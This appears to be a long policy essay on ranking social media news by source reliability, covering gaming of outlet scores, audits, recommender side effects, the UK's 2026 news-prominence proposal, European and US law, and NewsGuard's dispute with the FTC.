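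Fact-checkers had flagged only a small part of what the low-credibility domains published, so some of the unflagged harm came from those domains. The figure therefore doesn't compare mainstream newspapers with junk sites. Source ratings would have covered about 17 times as many views as the fact-checkers' flags did. Even so, the *Tribune* story alone got about 40% as many views as all the links to low-credibility domains. The estimates also rest on what survey respondents said they intended to do after seeing a headline, which may not match what they later did.

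People can also use accurate stories to support false claims. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2023, updated 2025) gives the example of a *Washington Post* headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". Suppose 80,000 people in a city are vaccinated and 20,000 are not, and that the disease kills one in 10,000 of the first group and three in 10,000 of the second. Eight vaccinated and six unvaccinated people die. The headline would be correct, even though the vaccinated people had a third of the unvaccinated people's risk.

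To find out how common this is, Goel and colleagues studied news links that about 450,000 American Twitter users shared between 2018 and 2021. They identified mainstream articles that the same people tended to share alongside articles from fake-news sites, and compared them with other articles from the same outlets. Software extracted simple claims from the text, such as "vaccine cause shingles", and checked whether they also appeared often in fake news or in statements that fact-checkers had rated false. The articles shared alongside fake news contained an average of 0.94 such claims. The others contained 0.58, which is roughly what one would expect by chance, because all news stories share some language. After the researchers adjusted for the politics of each article's audience, the articles shared alongside fake news still had 1.24 times the odds of containing at least one such claim.

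That is a modest difference, and the study didn't measure whether anyone was misled. But the articles averaged 121 sharers each, compared with 58 for a fake-news article. Some were old. In 2020, people who had shared false stories about voter fraud circulated a 2012 *New York Times* article about faulty postal ballots. Others reported real but isolated crimes, such as a West Virginia mail carrier's attempted election fraud, which people presented as evidence of massive fraud. Goel and colleagues suggest that people choose these articles partly because the outlets are credible. A feed that demoted junk sites would give people another reason to choose them.

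The limits of rating whole outlets are easy to see with some invented numbers.

| Outlets | Views | Share of views that go to misleading stories | Misleading views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,000 |
| Unreliable | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 |

Removing every unreliable outlet would cut misleading views by a third, from 30,000 to 20,000. The platform could achieve the same reduction by halving the misleading views that reliable outlets get. But if each misleading view from an unreliable outlet did three times as much harm as one from a reliable outlet, removing the unreliable outlets would prevent 60% of the harm. Removing them would also help some people much more than others. Someone who got half their news from unreliable outlets would see 96% fewer misleading stories.

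A platform that measures its success with source ratings wouldn't notice the 20,000 misleading views that remained. Many researchers would overlook such views for the same reason. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026), for example, gives each post the NewsGuard score of the site it links to, so an article like the *Tribune*'s would count as credible.

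The best remedy is to rate individual stories, starting with those that are reaching the most people. Crowd ratings cost $0.90 per story in an earlier study, so rating all 13,206 vaccine links would have cost about $12,000. But the raters would need to judge what a reader would conclude from the headline, because someone who checked only the facts would have approved the *Tribune* story. They also couldn't mark down every headline that made a vaccine sound dangerous, since some vaccines do have dangerous side effects. For old articles, a date label may be enough. In 2020, Facebook began warning people who were about to share a story more than 90 days old.

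### Gaming the score

The hypothetical *Port Ellery Courier* and its partisan rival, the *Ellery Patriot*, could both raise their NewsGuard scores without changing their reporting. The *Patriot* could gain 25 points in a week by disclosing its owner, naming its editors and writers, and labelling its advertisements, even if it corrected none of its false stories. If a platform put the NewsGuard score on a scale from 0 to 1 and added it to predicted engagement with a weight of 0.5, the ranking score of each *Patriot* story would rise by 0.125.

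A platform could avoid rewarding these small gains by setting a minimum score instead, but then outlets would have little reason to exceed it. In the theoretical model from *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), capable creators do just enough to pass a quality threshold, while less capable ones give up. If the minimum were 60, the *Courier*, with its 75 points, would gain nothing in the ranking by starting to publish corrections.

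Scores also usually belong to a web address, which someone can buy. Suppose the *Courier* published 40 accurate articles in 2024 and 40 in 2025, then closed, and a new owner used its address to publish 40 misleading ones in 2026. By a simple count, 67% of the site's articles would be accurate. The system designed by Eldifrawi and colleagues, which gives recent years more weight, would still put the share at 45%. If the sale happened mid-year, the system would give that year's articles the same weight whether they appeared before or after the sale. The platform would do better to discard the old score whenever a site changes hands, though a buyer may try to hide the sale.

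Imitating a trusted outlet can be even easier. *Brand-as-Memory* warns that AI models that read both images and text rate a story's credibility partly by the news brand attached to it. Someone could put a respected logo on a false story to make it seem credible, or a disreputable one on a true story to suppress it. Imitation may work on people too. *Impact of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Social Media Virality* found that anti-vaccine Facebook posts tended to get more likes if they copied the style of news or scientific reports. A platform can guard against copied logos by checking the web address, but readers can't do this when they see only a screenshot.

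Random audits are probably the best defence against most of these tactics, because an outlet can't know which of its articles the auditors will read. For example, they might check 20 articles chosen at random from each site.

| Share of the site's articles that are misleading | Chance that all 20 pass |
|---|---|
| 2% | 67% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 50% | About one in a million |

An audit this small would almost certainly expose a junk site that had bought a good name. It would be much worse at telling a careful newspaper from a slightly careless one. The auditors should choose articles in proportion to how often they are read. Otherwise, a site could hide a few popular false stories among thousands of accurate weather reports.

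### Outlets without a record

Most measures of reliability depend on an outlet's history. Few people outside Port Ellery have heard of the *Courier*, few websites link to it, and no Wikipedia article cites it. It therefore does badly on reader surveys, link analysis and Wikipedia's editing record, all because it is little known. Combining the three signals would make the platform more confident in its rating but add little information about the newspaper's journalism.

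A low score can also perpetuate itself. It keeps an outlet out of people's feeds, so they don't get to know it, and Epstein and colleagues found that people tend to distrust outlets they don't know.

Outlets in minority languages face a further disadvantage because the tools work less well for them. Models trained on Wikipedia edits are less accurate in small language editions, and Eldifrawi and colleagues tested their system only on English articles. But their method needs only a site's articles, so it could help new outlets in other languages if someone adapted it. For 60 of the 300 sites in their data, they used articles that the language model was unlikely to have seen in training, half of them from sites that did not exist when the model was released. The model couldn't identify the sites from the text of these articles, so it couldn't rely on their reputations.

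A platform can also test new outlets by showing their stories to a limited number of people. Suppose the platform in the earlier example gave ten new outlets 1,000 views each. If five of them were junk sites and half of those sites' stories were misleading, the trial would add 2,500 misleading views, a quarter of the number that removing all the unreliable outlets had prevented. Having readers rate 20 articles from each outlet before the trial would cost about $180 in total and should keep out nearly all the junk.

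A trial for news outlets should measure accuracy, not clicks. Many video platforms already test new videos on a small audience and promote those that people watch. *After One-Click Video* (2026) points out that producers can design a video's cover and first three seconds to pass this test, whatever the rest is like. In its simple model, if the number of new videos triples and the extra ones are all made to just pass, good videos make up only about 7% of the most heavily promoted group. The *Courier*'s trial would be fairer if the platform showed its stories mainly to people around Port Ellery, who can tell whether it got the council meeting right.

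Trials show users more things they might not like. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) models the trade-off between satisfying users now and keeping creators active in the long run. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025), a study of income inequality among creators on the membership site Patreon, recommends that platforms explain how they choose which new or less popular content to show. Without an explanation, a small outlet can't tell whether it failed a trial or never had one.

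### When trusted sources are wrong together

In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. Some scientists who studied how particles move through air disagreed, and the organisation later accepted that the virus spreads that way. A feed that ranked health posts by how well they matched official advice would have pushed the scientists' warnings down when they were most useful.

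This can happen even if every rating is reasonable. Suppose ten outlets are each wrong about 5% of the time. If they investigate a story independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is practically zero. If they all repeat the same official statement, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is 5%. An algorithm that counts their agreement as ten separate confirmations will be far too confident. The same error occurs if it counts agreement among language models with similar training as independent confirmation.

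Ratings can also penalize an outlet for reporting something true before it can be verified. Eldifrawi and colleagues' system classes an article as "mixed" if it can't verify part of the text. A newspaper that was first to report a scandal could lose points for that story, while outlets that repeated the official denial would keep theirs.

Nobody seems to have measured how often reliability ranking suppresses a correct minority view. Such suppression is probably rare, because most posts that contradict the experts are wrong. If 100 such posts appeared and two were right, demoting all 100 would be correct 98 times. But the two exceptions could matter more than the other 98, for example if they warned of a contaminated medicine. Item ratings wouldn't help much, because the raters would read the same newspapers as everyone else.

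A better approach would limit the damage by demoting disputed posts without removing them and still showing them to the author's followers. The platform could also re-examine a random sample of demoted posts after six months, when more facts are known. If several turned out to be right, it could restore their authors' scores and demote posts on the same subjects less heavily. An audit of promoted posts alone would miss these mistakes.

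### When the recommender learns from the change

A recommender system learns from what users do, including how they respond to posts that a platform promotes for their own good. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied the effects of an attempt by one of China's largest short-video platforms to get users to go to bed.

The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores for a random 10% of users. This is the same kind of change as adding a reliability term to a ranking formula. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it changed at most about one in 400 of a typical user's daily videos.

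In the treatment group, use of the app rose by 14.75% between 1 and 5 a.m. and by 2.18% overall. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group eight weeks after the campaign, but the increase in total use had faded after about six weeks.

Luo and colleagues think that the reminders led the system to raise its estimate of how much some users liked celebrities. It then recommended more entertainment to those users, and they stayed up to watch it. Games, anime and celebrity videos took up a larger share of the feed, and the subjects that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans already watched. Time spent on live streams, which a separate system recommends, didn't change. This makes it less likely that the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app.

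The researchers inferred this from changes in people's feeds, since they couldn't see inside the recommender. The effect also seems very large for one video under 30 seconds long. Late-night use nearly doubled among people who saw a reminder because of the bonus. It would be sensible to wait for a similar result elsewhere before relying on the exact figures.

Current affairs initially made up only 0.61% of recommendations. That share fell by 1.8% in relative terms during the campaign and was 1.3% lower, also in relative terms, over the next eight weeks. Because people were watching more videos overall, they were still offered slightly more current affairs videos than before. A platform that counted only the number of news items shown would have missed the fall in their share.

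A boost for reliable news could backfire in a similar way. Someone might watch a trustworthy report on an actor's trial, and the system might then recommend celebrity gossip. But learning from people's responses can also help. In the YouTube trial, it led the algorithm to keep recommending more news. A platform could prevent the drift into gossip by leaving responses to boosted items out of the training data, but it would then lose the additional news recommendations too. It would be safer to keep a comparison group for several months and track what fills the rest of the feed.

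### What publishers produce in response

Ranking also affects what people decide to publish. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking systems reward some messages, and people who post learn from this what will spread. Over time this changes what is available for anyone to see. An algorithm could therefore do serious harm, or good, even if experiments find that it has little effect on its users' opinions. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further and thinks the influence of audiences on producers is by far the largest effect of social media.

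This argument is plausible, but direct evidence is scarce, partly because the usual experiments can't provide it. Add News had too few participants for any newspaper to notice the extra readers, let alone hire a reporter because of them. To measure the effect on publishers, a platform could give reliability more weight in some regions or languages than in others for a year, then compare what outlets in each group produced.

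Reliability ranking could make junk unprofitable without making careful reporting profitable. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a publisher earns $1 for every 1,000 views. A junk story that software wrote for $2 gets 5,000 views and makes a profit of $3. If ranking cuts its audience by 70%, the story loses 50 cents, and the publisher has a reason to stop producing such stories. A report on a court case costs $300 and gets 60,000 views, so it loses $240. If ranking doubled its audience, it would still lose $180.

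*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* suggests one way ranking might support better work. In its model, a platform sometimes shows high-quality content to people who don't value it enough to justify the time they spend on it, because their attention encourages creators to make more of it for people who do. Participants in Add News may have been in a similar position, since any benefit to journalism would have gone mainly to other readers.

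Publishers of false stories may also respond by trying harder to spread them. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that vaccine-sceptical communities produced about 25% of the sampled tweets before Twitter introduced its moderation policies and about 60% by the end of 2022. Their retweet rate also rose, from about one per 500 followers to one per 200. The policies may have provoked some of this, but supporters of vaccination may also have lost interest once most people were vaccinated. Twitter removed tweets and suspended accounts, so a less visible change in ranking might cause less resentment.

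### Which remedies help with which failures

| Failure | Item ratings | Appeals | Trial exposure | Random audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading stories from reliable outlets | Large help if raters judge headlines | Little help | No help | Some help, by showing how common they are |
| Gaming | Some help | Little help | Could make it worse | Large help |
| Outlets without a record | Large help | Some help | Large help | Little help |
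| Shared error | Little help | Some help, but late | Little help | Some help if they cover demoted posts |
| Recommender adaptation | No help | No help | No help | Some help if they cover whole feeds for months |
| Changes in what publishers produce | Some help, by rewarding good stories from any outlet | Little help | Some help, by giving new outlets a chance | Some help, by making cheating less profitable |

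These ratings are a judgement based on how each failure works, since no platform has published a test of all four remedies.

The *Courier* might appeal a score that was too low, but the *Patriot* would never appeal one that was too high. If a platform relied on appeals alone, its scores would therefore drift upwards, especially for large publishers that can afford staff to argue their case. Audits can correct errors in both directions.

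Appeals are also slow compared with a feed. If the *Courier* won its case after a week, most people would have moved on from the story the platform had wrongly demoted, so the decision would mainly help the newspaper's next story. To make up for some of the loss, the platform could show the original story again to people in Port Ellery, if it was still news.

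## Who decides which sources are reliable

To appeal against a low score, the *Port Ellery Courier* has to know who gave it and who can overrule them. The state could decide which sources count as reliable, or leave the choice to an independent standards body, the platform, an open community like Wikipedia's, or each user. In June 2026 the British government proposed a prominence rule for news on social media, a legal duty to make certain providers' content easy to find, but did not say who would choose the providers.

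### Five possible deciders

| Decider | Who can appeal | Who can inspect the criteria | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | An excluded outlet, usually through the courts | Anyone, if the law states them | A government favours friendly outlets |
| Independent standards body | Usually the outlets it assesses | Anyone, if it publishes its code | Its funders or large members choose the board |
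| Platform | Whoever the company or the law allows | Mostly its own staff | Owners, advertisers or politicians put pressure on it |
| Open community | Anyone willing to argue | Anyone, including the past debates | A small, persistent group wears down the others |
| Individual user | Nobody | Only the user | Partisan campaigns, or the platform's default settings |

A right of appeal does little for an outlet that can't afford to use it. If a government decides which sources are reliable, a court can force it to reconsider, but the case could cost more than the *Courier* earns in a year. On Wikipedia, the newspaper's editor could present new evidence for free, though persuading a group of strangers might take weeks. If users choose their own sources, the *Courier* can only persuade them one at a time.

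Published criteria help outsiders prove unfair treatment, but they also show outlets what to imitate. Wikipedia publishes its debates as well as its rules, which has given critics plenty of material to use when accusing it of political bias.

Capture does the most damage when every platform uses the same list. Suppose five equally large platforms each choose their own ratings, and one of them wrongly demotes the *Courier*. The newspaper becomes less visible to a fifth of its potential audience. If the law makes all five use one list, the same mistake affects the whole audience. Letting platforms choose their own ratings offers little protection, however, if all five buy them from the same company.

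### The UK proposal

The government set out its plan on 23 June 2026 in the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Watch this Space* (2026), a green paper (consultation document). British television already has a prominence rule, which gives the first five channels on a TV set to public service media. The Media Act 2024 extends prominence to those broadcasters' apps on smart TVs, but the Act is not yet fully in force, according to CMS's *Government consultation on a new direction for UK media*.

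The UK Government now wants to "explore legislative options" for a separate rule on trustworthy news. Social media companies, and perhaps video-sharing platforms, would have to make news from public service media easy to find, and might have to do the same for national and local newspapers. In one example from its *Plans for prominence of trusted news sources on social media*, these publishers would be more likely to appear at the top when people search for news. That would be a much smaller change than putting news into the feeds of people who hadn't looked for any.

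Ian Murray, the media minister, told journalists that the government planned to ask companies to make the changes voluntarily and could legislate if they refused (Tobitt, 2026, *News publishers could be made prominent at top of Youtube*).

The government lists six principles for the rule. Each leaves an important question open.

| Principle | What the government says | An open question |
|---|---|---|
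| Audience led | Balance prominence with users' control | Could users switch it off? |
| Future-proofed | Adapt to different platforms and to advances in AI | Would it apply to AI answers? |
| Outcomes based | Let platforms choose how to achieve the required outcomes | Is the outcome news shown, news read or something learned? |
| Comprehensive and relevant | Give people in every part of the UK relevant news, balancing national and local outlets | How would a platform know who is local? |
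| Plurality of views | Promote only high-quality sources without reducing the range of news | What happens when these two aims conflict? |
| Open and transparent criteria | Choose providers openly, with checks and balances, and protect media freedom | Who chooses, and who hears appeals? |

Whether the rule does any good could depend on the answer to the third question. A platform required to show a certain number of news posts could put them where most people scroll past them. In the Add News trial, people saw more reliable news but did no better on questions about it.

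### The publisher definition

The government hasn't decided what makes a provider trustworthy. It suggests starting from the definition of a "recognised news publisher" in the Online Safety Act 2023. Broadcasters that publish news under a licence from Ofcom, the media regulator, qualify. Other organisations have to meet several conditions:

- Their main purpose is to publish news-related material, which different people create under editorial control.
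- They publish it in the course of a business, which can be non-profit.
- They follow a standards code and have a way of resolving complaints.
- They have a business address in the UK.

None of these conditions measures accuracy. Under the Act, a publisher can write its own code. If the *Courier* and its partisan rival, the *Ellery Patriot*, were British, each could qualify by adopting a code and a complaints procedure, and the *Patriot* could keep publishing false stories. A doctor who worked alone making careful videos would not qualify, because the material has to come from more than one person.

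Parliament wrote the definition to help protect news publishers from the Act's rules on harmful content. A broad definition suits that purpose because mistakenly excluding a newspaper could restrict its freedom. A prominence rule needs a narrower definition, since every extra outlet on the list reduces the benefit to the others.

The government may add duties, such as greater transparency, better handling of complaints or stricter standards for using AI. Murray also raised the possibility of giving public service status to individual pieces of content instead of organisations, and said that some of YouTube's content might qualify. That would move the system from rating sources towards rating individual items, which would require far more decisions.

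### The case for prominence

The government begins its argument by noting that more than half of British adults get news from social media, where algorithms may favour attention over accuracy. After the Southport stabbings in 2024, Ofcom noted that recommendation algorithms had played a pivotal part in spreading misleading and divisive stories. Government-commissioned research found that local media helped calm the subsequent riots by reporting what police and community leaders said.

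The Department for Culture, Media and Sport also cites research in which people who used public service news were better informed and less polarised. This research is weaker evidence for a prominence rule, because well-informed people may be more likely to choose the BBC.

Demos, a think tank, supports the plan because platforms, unlike television, have no rules on how they rank content. Supporters also worry about broadcasting's move online. London Freelance's *Defend public service broadcasters* argues that without guaranteed prominence, YouTube's owner could in effect turn off the BBC and its competitors. By late 2025 the BBC and YouTube each had about 19% of British video viewing, so a change to YouTube's algorithm could matter as much as a change to the TV channel list once did.

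Even without a state rule, platforms favor some sources over others. YouTube, for example, already promotes news sources it considers authoritative, using scores that outlets can't see. A law could at least make the criteria public and give excluded outlets someone to appeal to.

### Objections from platforms, creators and people who distrust the BBC

According to Sood, YouTube has warned creators that the rule could make recommendations feel less personal. YouTube already boosts some news outlets, so part of its objection must be to losing control over which outlets it boosts and by how much.

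Creators have more to lose. *The Government's Media Green Paper Is a Threat to Free Speech* (Murphy, 2026) argues from the left that the plan would silence critics of the economic ideas that dominate mainstream broadcasting. Murphy says the proposal is for platforms to promote only officially designated publishers. The green paper doesn't go that far, but promoting some posts necessarily lowers others in the ranking.

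How much audience a source would lose by not being designated depends on the design. If three places in a feed of 35 went to designated outlets, everyone else would lose about 9% of the places. If designated outlets filled the whole first screen during a riot, an independent reporter at the scene might lose nearly all of their audience when their reporting was most useful.

Other critics reject the idea that the broadcasters deserve special trust. *My response to the government's consultation on social media* (The Whip Line, 2026) says that even the BBC has been wrong and that accuracy, not status, should determine who gets seen. This is a good objection to a permanent list of trusted sources, but ratings of individual stories may arrive too late during a fast-moving event.

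There are also early signs of how politicians might try to use such a list. In a Lords debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Media Green Paper* (2026), a speaker recalled that a Labour MP had urged the culture secretary to consider "reining in GB News", a right-leaning channel with an Ofcom licence. The culture secretary sidestepped the question. GB News would qualify under the Online Safety Act definition, so a government that wanted to leave it out would have to add a condition the channel didn't meet. An impartiality condition might be reasonable in itself but also a convenient way to exclude a critic.

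### What happened after the consultation closed

The consultation ended on 31 August. Two days later, according to The Next Web's *The US asked Britain to drop its plan to promote trusted news*, the US government asked Britain to withdraw the plan and argued that authoritarian governments could copy it. In its submission, it described a forced boost for favoured outlets as "not meaningfully different than outright removal" for the others. That exaggerates the effect of a rule that reserved only a few places, because people could still find and share everything else. The US worry about its own outlets is better founded, since the Online Safety Act definition requires a British address. The Free Speech Union, a British campaign group, said in *The White House has slammed Labour's censorious media plans* that the submission matched many of its own concerns.

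Newspapers were divided over the plan. *US issues ‘censorship’ warning over UK plan to boost ‘public service’ news* (Tobitt, 2026) summarised the main responses. The News Media Association, which represents national and regional publishers, said that a state-backed definition of trustworthiness would be press regulation by the back door. It also expected platforms to comply in the easiest way, by promoting the BBC and ITV. A newspaper might then spend money breaking a story and lose the audience to a broadcaster's version.

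The association doubted that prominence would earn newspapers money. A television channel with more viewers can charge more for advertising, but a newspaper earns nothing from someone who reads its headline on Facebook and scrolls on. The association also asked how platforms could show local news to local people without tracking where they live. It would rather the competition regulator reduced the large platforms' market power, according to InPublishing's *Government's prominence plans risk press freedom, warns News Media Association*. The regulator has already ordered Google to give publishers more control over how its AI features use their work.

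In its response, the BBC suggested using existing competition and online safety law to improve transparency, ranking and attribution for a wide range of news providers. The National Union of Journalists called automatic status for public service media "perhaps the simplest method" but feared that it could put independent journalists out of business. The union wanted algorithms to rank accurate information from trusted sources above other posts on the same topic, but someone would still have to decide which sources to trust.

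The plan continued after Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Lisa Nandy remained culture secretary. The Commons scheduled a debate for 8 September. Later that month, Taylor (2026) was still asking in *Platforms Will Push Back* whether the idea was workable. The government does not appear to have published a response to the consultation since.

### Could an independent body decide?

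Handing the choice to an independent body would make it harder for ministers to reward their friends. But people in Britain have long disputed which press regulators are independent. After the Leveson inquiry into newspapers' conduct, a royal charter created the Press Recognition Panel to approve press regulators. The panel has approved only one, Impress, which most large newspapers refuse to join.

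The Press Recognition Panel considers the Online Safety Act definition too broad and objects that it treats publishers with effective independent oversight the same as those that handle complaints themselves (*PRP publishes response to the Government's media Green Paper consultation*, 2026). The Independent Media Association, whose members belong to Impress, wants the rule to reward publishers that submit to independent regulation. The News Media Association wants a promise that prominence will never depend on joining an approved regulator.

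Most of these groups favour criteria that would suit their own members or give them more influence. Their arguments may still be right, but their self-interest shows how much pressure any standards body would face once its decisions affected traffic. *Prominence for news online* (2026), by the media research firm Enders Analysis, calls defining quality news "extremely difficult" and choosing who decides a further problem.

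One safeguard would be to divide the decision among institutions. Parliament could write broad criteria, an independent body could apply them and publish its reasons, and a tribunal could hear appeals. Someone who wanted to favour the *Patriot* would then need to influence more than one institution. The independent body could also audit a random sample of each outlet's stories.

### Germany's public-value rules

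The media treaty between Germany's federal states, in force since 2020, has a narrower prominence rule that covers the menus of devices such as smart TVs, not social media feeds. Public broadcasters qualify automatically. Private providers can apply to the state media authorities, which are independent of the government and choose those that contribute most to the variety of opinions and programmes. Successful applicants keep the status for three years.

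The authorities consider factors such as how much political and local news a provider carries, how much of its content it produces itself, and how many of its staff have professional training. These are easier to measure than errors, and a regulator can apply them without ruling on whether a story is true. However, a channel could do well on all three by employing trained journalists to produce hours of slanted political coverage.

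For social media and search, Germany requires transparency and fair treatment instead of prominence. Companies have to publish the main criteria that determine what people see. They may not systematically disadvantage journalistic outlets without good reason, and an outlet that thinks this has happened to it can complain to a media authority. A reliability score could count as a good reason if the company applied it consistently. The *Courier* would then have grounds for complaint if the company gave a similar newspaper a better score.

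### Two European laws

The European Media Freedom Act gives news outlets some protection without promoting them. Since August 2025, an outlet has been able to declare to a very large platform that it is editorially independent, follows recognised editorial standards and doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review. If the platform accepts the declaration, it generally has to give the outlet its reasons and 24 hours to reply before suspending it or restricting one of its posts for breaking the platform's rules. The reply period can be shorter in a crisis.

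This could help a newspaper that an automated system had misjudged, but it could also protect a false story during the hours when it spreads fastest. The platform decides whether to accept a declaration, and can ask a regulator when it doubts an outlet's standards. The protection applies when a platform enforces its content rules. It is less clear whether the protection would cover a slight demotion based on a reliability score applied to every outlet.

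The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess whether their services endanger things like elections, public debate or public health, and to reduce any serious risks. The law lists changes to recommender systems as one way to do this. A platform could therefore rank by reliability to meet its duty, but the law doesn't require this, and there is no official list of outlets to prefer. Independent auditors check compliance, and approved researchers can ask for data.

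These platforms must also offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of someone's behaviour or characteristics. Many offer a chronological feed, but in the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content than the default ones. A feed that ranked posts by the same reliability scores for everyone would also avoid profiling, and might serve people better.

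Australia plans its own law to give people more choice over their feeds. When asked, the communications minister, Anika Wells, did not say whether people would have to opt in or out of algorithms, according to the Australian Government. The default could matter more than the right to choose, since few people change default settings.

### Why the United States could not easily copy the UK

American law leaves this decision mainly to the platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered two state laws that limited how large platforms could moderate content. Texas's law barred them from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Florida's law, among other things, barred them from demoting large "journalistic enterprises" because of the content they published. A platform that ranked outlets by reliability would have risked breaking both laws.

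The Court sent the cases back without deciding whether the laws were valid, because the lower courts had not considered all the services the laws might cover. But a majority explained that when a platform selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards, the First Amendment protects its choices much as it protects a newspaper editor's. The government can't override those choices simply because it wants a better balance of views.

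The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no independent content standards. Ranking by reliability may therefore have stronger constitutional protection than ranking purely by predicted clicks, because it expresses a judgement about what deserves attention.

A law like the UK proposal would probably fail in US courts if officials chose outlets for their trustworthiness. The closest precedent in its favour is the *Turner* cases of the 1990s, in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. It did so largely because the law did not depend on what the stations broadcast, whereas a rule that favoured trustworthy journalism would depend on what outlets publish.

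The same freedom leaves outlets with few remedies. If an American platform gave the *Courier* a low score out of carelessness or political dislike, the newspaper could complain publicly but would usually have no legal right to a higher ranking.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

Officials can also influence ratings by pressuring the companies that produce or use them. NewsGuard produces ratings that advertisers use to keep their ads off unreliable sites. In February 2026, it sued the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. NewsGuard says the FTC demanded its internal records, then approved a merger between two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on conditions that prevented the merged company from using ratings like NewsGuard's.

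Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster unhappy with its NewsGuard rating, had complained about NewsGuard. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) describes the FTC's actions against NewsGuard as retaliation for constitutionally protected opinions. The FTC treats the wider issue as one of competition. In April, the FTC (2026) and a group of states took action against what they called collusion between the largest advertising agencies.

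Agreements between competitors can be illegal even when they concern political content. If five agencies agreed to boycott Newsmax, that could be a competition problem. But an agency that buys a rating and makes its own decision is doing what any customer might do. The merger condition, as NewsGuard describes it, would prevent these independent decisions as well as joint boycotts.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that government officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech. In August 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC investigation of Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, after finding signs of "retaliatory animus" (Techdirt, *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC's Politically Motivated Attack*, 2025).

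By early October 2026, NewsGuard's case was before the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges asked its lawyer what kind of harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. Such harm can be hard to prove because a customer that decides not to buy ratings may never say why. The investigation and settlement could also deter a platform from buying ratings, even if NewsGuard eventually won.

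### Do news apps favour left-leaning outlets?

The Media Research Center, which also attacked Wikipedia's source list, has accused Apple News, Google News and similar apps of favouring left-leaning outlets. It counts the stories the apps feature prominently and classifies each outlet as left, centre or right, using labels from AllSides.

As with Wikipedia's list, counting the featured outlets on each political side can't separate political bias from differences in reliability. Suppose an app chooses from 100 outlets and features half of the reliable ones and none of the others. If one side has more reliable outlets, more of its outlets could be featured even if the app ignores politics.

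| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable outlets available | 40 | 10 |
| Unreliable outlets available | 10 | 40 |
| Outlets featured | 20 | 5 |

Suppose an app can choose from 40 reliable left-leaning outlets and 10 reliable right-leaning ones. If it featured the same share of each group, 80% of the featured outlets would lean left. If it instead featured 24 of the left-leaning outlets and only one of the right-leaning ones, it would have chosen 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, which would be good evidence of bias. The Media Research Center's method would show a lean to the left in both cases.

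The measured lean also depends on how outlets are labelled. If 40 of 100 featured stories came from clearly left-leaning outlets and another 25 from outlets on the border between left and centre, the left's share could be 40% or 65%. Counting stories can also exaggerate a lean if left-leaning outlets publish more of them, or if some right-leaning outlets have chosen not to supply the app.

Critics who say the apps lean left think reliability ratings do too, so citing those ratings won't settle the dispute. Researchers could run a fairer test by collecting articles from left- and right-leaning outlets, removing the outlets' names, and having equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate the articles' accuracy after checking the evidence. They could then see whether the apps featured similarly rated articles from both groups of outlets equally often.
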